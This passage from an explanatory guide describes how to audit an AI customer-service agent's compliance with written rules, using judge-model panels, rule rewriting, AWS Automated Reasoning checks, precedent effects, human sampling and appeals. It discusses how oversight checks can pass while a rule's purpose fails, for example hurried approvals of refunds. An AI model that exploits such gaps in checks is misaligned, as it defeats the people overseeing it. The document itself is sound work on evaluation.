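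| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The best instruction for each rule reduced entropy by a quarter to a third, but no one instruction was best for every rule. The instruction to treat lists as complete worked best for the rules on equality and human control, and worst for the rule on assumptions. An evaluator would have to find the best instruction for each rule on one set of cases and confirm it on another.

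She would also need a reason to think the instruction fits the rule. Judges who all read the ban on vehicles in the park narrowly would agree that it forbids Fuller's memorial truck, whether or not the town council wanted that.

Judges can also be inconsistent when they apply several rules at once. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), which builds on the Princeton work, reports less inconsistency under revised sets of rules that specify which rule takes priority and when a rule doesn't apply. The shop could use a priority rule to resolve the conflict between its 200-word limit and its 350-word returns policy.

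### Rewriting the rules

In the second experiment, He, Nadeem and colleagues changed the rules. This time the panel was a single model that judged each reply twelve times, once under each instruction, so the entropies can't be compared with those above. They trained a smaller model to propose new wordings, rewarding it when the twelve verdicts agreed and, to a lesser extent, for changing few characters.

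| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
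| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These large reductions held on 5,000 conversations that the researchers had not used for the rewriting. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and for each of the five rules a majority thought the new wording mostly kept the meaning. A simpler method, which prompted a model for revisions without penalizing large edits, passed this test for only one rule. It turned the rule on long-term risks into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme".

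Even the approved rewrites seem to have increased agreement partly by changing what the rules require. The first one turned a duty to oppose torture into a ban on condoning it. A reply with a pasta recipe arguably breaks the duty but clearly doesn't break the ban. Few everyday conversations involve torture, so the ban leaves the judges little to disagree about. The last two rules may have changed in the opposite direction, with the judges agreeing that nearly every reply fails, since a recipe, for example, doesn't prioritise reducing global risks. Entropy can't distinguish these outcomes because it is zero whether all the judges pass a reply or all of them fail it.

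The seven people saw only the wordings, not the verdicts. A better test would compare the verdicts under both versions on cases that the rule's author has already decided. He, Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee the author's intent.

Changing a rule can improve it. Anthropic probably wanted its chatbot to avoid condoning torture, rather than denounce it in unrelated answers such as recipes. But such a change is still an amendment, so the rule's author should approve it.

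### Translating policy into logic

Another approach is to have language models translate a written policy into logic and leave the reasoning to a program. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that compares chatbot answers with a company's policy in this way. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works:

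1. A language model translates the policy document into variables and if-then rules, which people can inspect, test and correct.
2. Several language models, three in the main test, separately translate a customer's question and the chatbot's answer into premises and a claim.
3. A *solver*, a program that determines whether logical statements can all be true together, compares these translations. By default, all of them have to agree.
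4. The solver checks the claim against the policy rules.

The service returns one of seven verdicts. In the table's examples, the shop's only policy rule is that a refund above $500 needs approval.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the policy and the premises | "Your $600 refund needs approval" |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts them | "Your $600 refund needs no approval" |
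| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | "Your refund needs no approval", with no amount given |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the policy or each other | The customer gives the same refund as $300 and as $600 |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree | The customer mentions "two $300 refunds", and the models enter different amounts |
| No translation | The policy has no variables for the statement | "The blue chair looks nicer" |
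| Too complex | The text exceeds the size limits | A very long conversation |

When a translation is ambiguous, the service returns two competing versions and a situation in which they differ, so an auditor can see what the models disagreed about.

This verdict covers only the question and answer. The first step sets a single reading of the policy, which stands unless the person who checks it notices a problem. If that step defines the refund amount as the total for an order, all the models may enter $600 for the two chairs and agree, even if the shop meant the amount of each payment. An and colleagues found a similar gap in Ryanair's refund policy, which allows refunds for delays of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim one.

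To measure accuracy, the researchers ran 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each against policies that nobody had corrected by hand. The correct answer was "valid" for 1,131 of the 1,689 decisions.

| Method | Correct approvals (of 1,131) | Wrong approvals (of 558) | Soundness | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| The same with one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% |
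| Three judge verdicts that must agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% |

*Soundness* here means the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. A checker that never approved anything would score 100%, so the service's 99.4% is high in large part because it seldom approves. Precision, the share of "valid" verdicts that are correct, matters more to someone who receives one. About 1 in 18 of the service's "valid" verdicts was wrong, compared with about 1 in 14 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which approved more than three times as many correct answers.

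An and colleagues defend this trade-off by arguing that a wrong approval harms a customer, whereas a company can revise an unapproved answer or pass it to an employee. The trade-off makes sense for a bank's chatbot but is less attractive to an evaluator, who would have to send 85% of the correct answers to human reviewers.

Human correction of the policy helped. For Ryanair's policy, several hours of work raised correct approvals from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced wrong approvals from 2 to 0 out of 18. However, zero wrong approvals in 18 cases is still compatible with a wrong-approval rate of up to 15%, and only about a third of the tests were new to the corrected policy.

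Other researchers test the translation. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system that numbers every requirement, links each formal rule to its clause, and has a model translate the rule back into English without seeing the original. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translate a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again, then use a formal tool to check whether the two logical versions are equivalent. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses a formal grammar of English to list possible translations, because a sentence can have more than one legitimate reading. These methods catch mistakes, but they will miss a misreading that is repeated in every translation, so someone who knows the policy still has to read the result.

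### Making judgement traceable

Where people or judge models decide, an auditor needs to see how they reached each verdict. Six practices help, and each has a cost.

Before the test, the evaluator publishes her reading of each constraint, for example that the refund limit applies to the total for an order. The shop can then object before there are any results to argue about. But publishing a reading can close a question too early. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how rival readings and the debate about them can disappear when a language model settles a contested term, and an evaluator can cause the same loss. She can limit it by listing the readings she rejected and why. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) adds that ambiguity can help a rule adapt to unforeseen circumstances, such as the shop's new gift-card tool. The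 published reading therefore needs a version number and a way to revise it between tests.

**Decided cases.** Once reviewers have decided that "you may have further rights under consumer law" is legal advice, later reviewers should treat similar replies the same way or record a relevant difference. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) stresses that precedent sometimes makes judges follow decisions they disagree with. Following precedent makes verdicts more consistent, but a wrong decision keeps producing wrong verdicts.

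Judge models may not use past cases as intended. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 65 borderline refund, warranty and claims requests, along with three similar past cases. Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39 percentage points. Telling the model not to rely on those decisions only reduced the effect to 29 points.

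Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did not detectably follow the recorded decisions, but the cases still affected their answers. When a search program supplied correctly decided cases, the models' agreement with human answers fell by 20 and 15 points, respectively. Clear cases for approval may have made the borderline request look weak by comparison. The models were instructed to apply the written criteria rather than treat past cases as binding, so a judge with different instructions might do better. The evaluator should test this before she relies on it.

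Reviewers need an **"undetermined" verdict** for cases that the evidence or the rule doesn't settle. They should also record the reason, because different kinds of disagreement can get the same score. Dong and colleagues score disagreement as 4m(1 − m), where m is the average probability that raters give to "permitted". The score is 1 if ten raters all put it at 50%, and also if five are certain of "permitted" and five of "prohibited". The first group may need more information, whereas the second needs someone to choose a reading. Reviewers can use this verdict to avoid hard decisions, and a developer can use it to drop awkward cases from the total. Publishing the violation rate as a range prevents the second problem. With 9 discourteous replies and 12 undetermined ones out of 300, the rate is between 3% and 7%.

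**Blind double judging.** Two reviewers judge each case without seeing the other's verdict or knowing which version of the agent they are reading. A third settles any disagreement. This doubles the work, and two reviewers with the same training can make the same mistake. The final verdict can look more certain than it is. Yao, Chen and colleagues had three people who did not know the expected answers judge 40 of their requests, and report that the policy did not directly settle 35 of them. The evaluator should therefore keep the original verdicts as well as the final one.

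An evaluator can measure a judge model's errors by having people review a sample of its decisions. Suppose the judge flags 60 of 1,000 conversations for legal advice. Reviewers read all 60 and confirm 45. They also read 200 of the 940 unflagged conversations, chosen at random, and find 2 violations, which suggests that the judge missed about 9 in total. The estimated violation rate is then (45 + 9) / 1,000 ≈ 5.4%. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the total missed from only 2 cases. The 95% interval for that total extends to about 34, so the true rate could be nearly 8%. For a more precise estimate, reviewers would have to read many more unflagged conversations, and the evaluator has to measure the error again whenever the agent or the judge changes.

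The shop can appeal a verdict, and someone who took no part in it decides again from the same record and published reading. He, Nadeem and colleagues point out that courts have appellate review of how judges interpret the law, while the methods developers use to train models on written principles have nothing comparable. Appeals are slow, and they correct only the mistakes that count against the shop, because nobody appeals a verdict that wrongly favoured it. Suppose reviewers find 15 violations in 300 replies, but 6 of these are mistakes and they have missed 6 others. The reported rate of 5% is still correct because the errors cancel out. If the shop wins an appeal on all 6 mistakes, the rate falls to 3%, which is too low. The appeal reviewer should therefore also recheck a random sample of passes.

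### A plan for the shop's agent

The evaluator can now write a plan for all four constraints. She and the shop agree on the readings, and she publishes them before the first run.

| Constraint | What code decides | What a judge decides | What the evaluator records | What an auditor can redo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit | Whether a reply has more than 200 strings separated by spaces, leaving out the exact text of the returns policy | Nothing | Every reply, the policy text and the script | Every verdict, exactly |
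| Refund rule | Whether refunds on an order, including gift cards, pass $500 in total without an earlier approval of that payment by a listed employee | In a sample of approvals, whether the employee considered the request | Payments, gift cards, approvals, the list of approvers and the conversations | Every code verdict, under this reading or another; the sampled judgements with new reviewers |
| Ban on legal advice | Whether the judge's two answers add up to a violation; which conversations people read | Whether the agent describes a legal right or duty, and whether it applies this to the customer's case | Conversations, rubric, judge version, both answers, decided cases and human verdicts | The combination and the totals, exactly; the judge's answers, if its model is frozen; the human verdicts with new reviewers |
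| Courtesy rule | Which replies people read, and the totals | Whether a reasonable customer would find the reply polite | Both blind verdicts, the reasons, the final verdict and any appeal | The totals, exactly; the verdicts with new reviewers, who should find a similar rate |

The refund check needs a separate approval for each payment that takes the total above $500, so an employee can no longer approve a whole day's refunds in advance.

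For the ban on legal advice, the plan has a model judge label what happened and a program derive the verdict from the labels, as in TRAC. A reviewer who disputes a violation can point to the label she thinks is wrong. The judge reads whole conversations, because an agent could explain the law in one message and apply it to the customer in the next. Reviewers then measure the judge's error as described above. The evaluator doesn't use a keyword filter to decide which conversations the judge reads, because the judge would never see legal advice that the filter missed.

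The evaluator should report the four results separately. Averaging them into one compliance score would mix exact counts with estimates that depend on the reviewers, and thousands of correct word counts could outweigh a few unapproved refunds.

### When every part passes and the purpose fails

Critics of the plan can object that a constraint is more than the parts an evaluator can check. Suppose an employee separately approves 50 refunds in two minutes. Every payment has an earlier approval by a listed employee, so the code finds no violation, even though the shop wanted someone to think about each refund. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns of the same problem. If a policy has no variable for whether a doctor's note is genuine, the service might accept "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". It will probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated,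 but someone has to read that warning.

The best reply is to keep one overall judgement. The shop writes down what each constraint is for, and reviewers read a sample of conversations and logs that passed every part and judge only whether the purpose was met. They would notice the 50 approvals given in two minutes. The evaluator reports such cases separately and leaves the original verdicts alone, since changing them would let her rewrite the criterion after seeing the results. She can propose a better criterion for the next test.

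A reviewer who judged the whole constraint from the start could also miss the hurried approvals if she read only the conversations, and an auditor might not be able to tell whether she had checked how long each approval took. Writing down the parts of the constraint lets the auditor see that no part covers the time spent on each approval.

Even if reviewers find nothing wrong in 100 randomly chosen cases, as many as 3% of the cases that passed could still defeat the refund rule's purpose. The reviewers also need to know that purpose, so the shop's managers first have to agree whether the rule is there to limit losses or to have employees inspect expensive returns.
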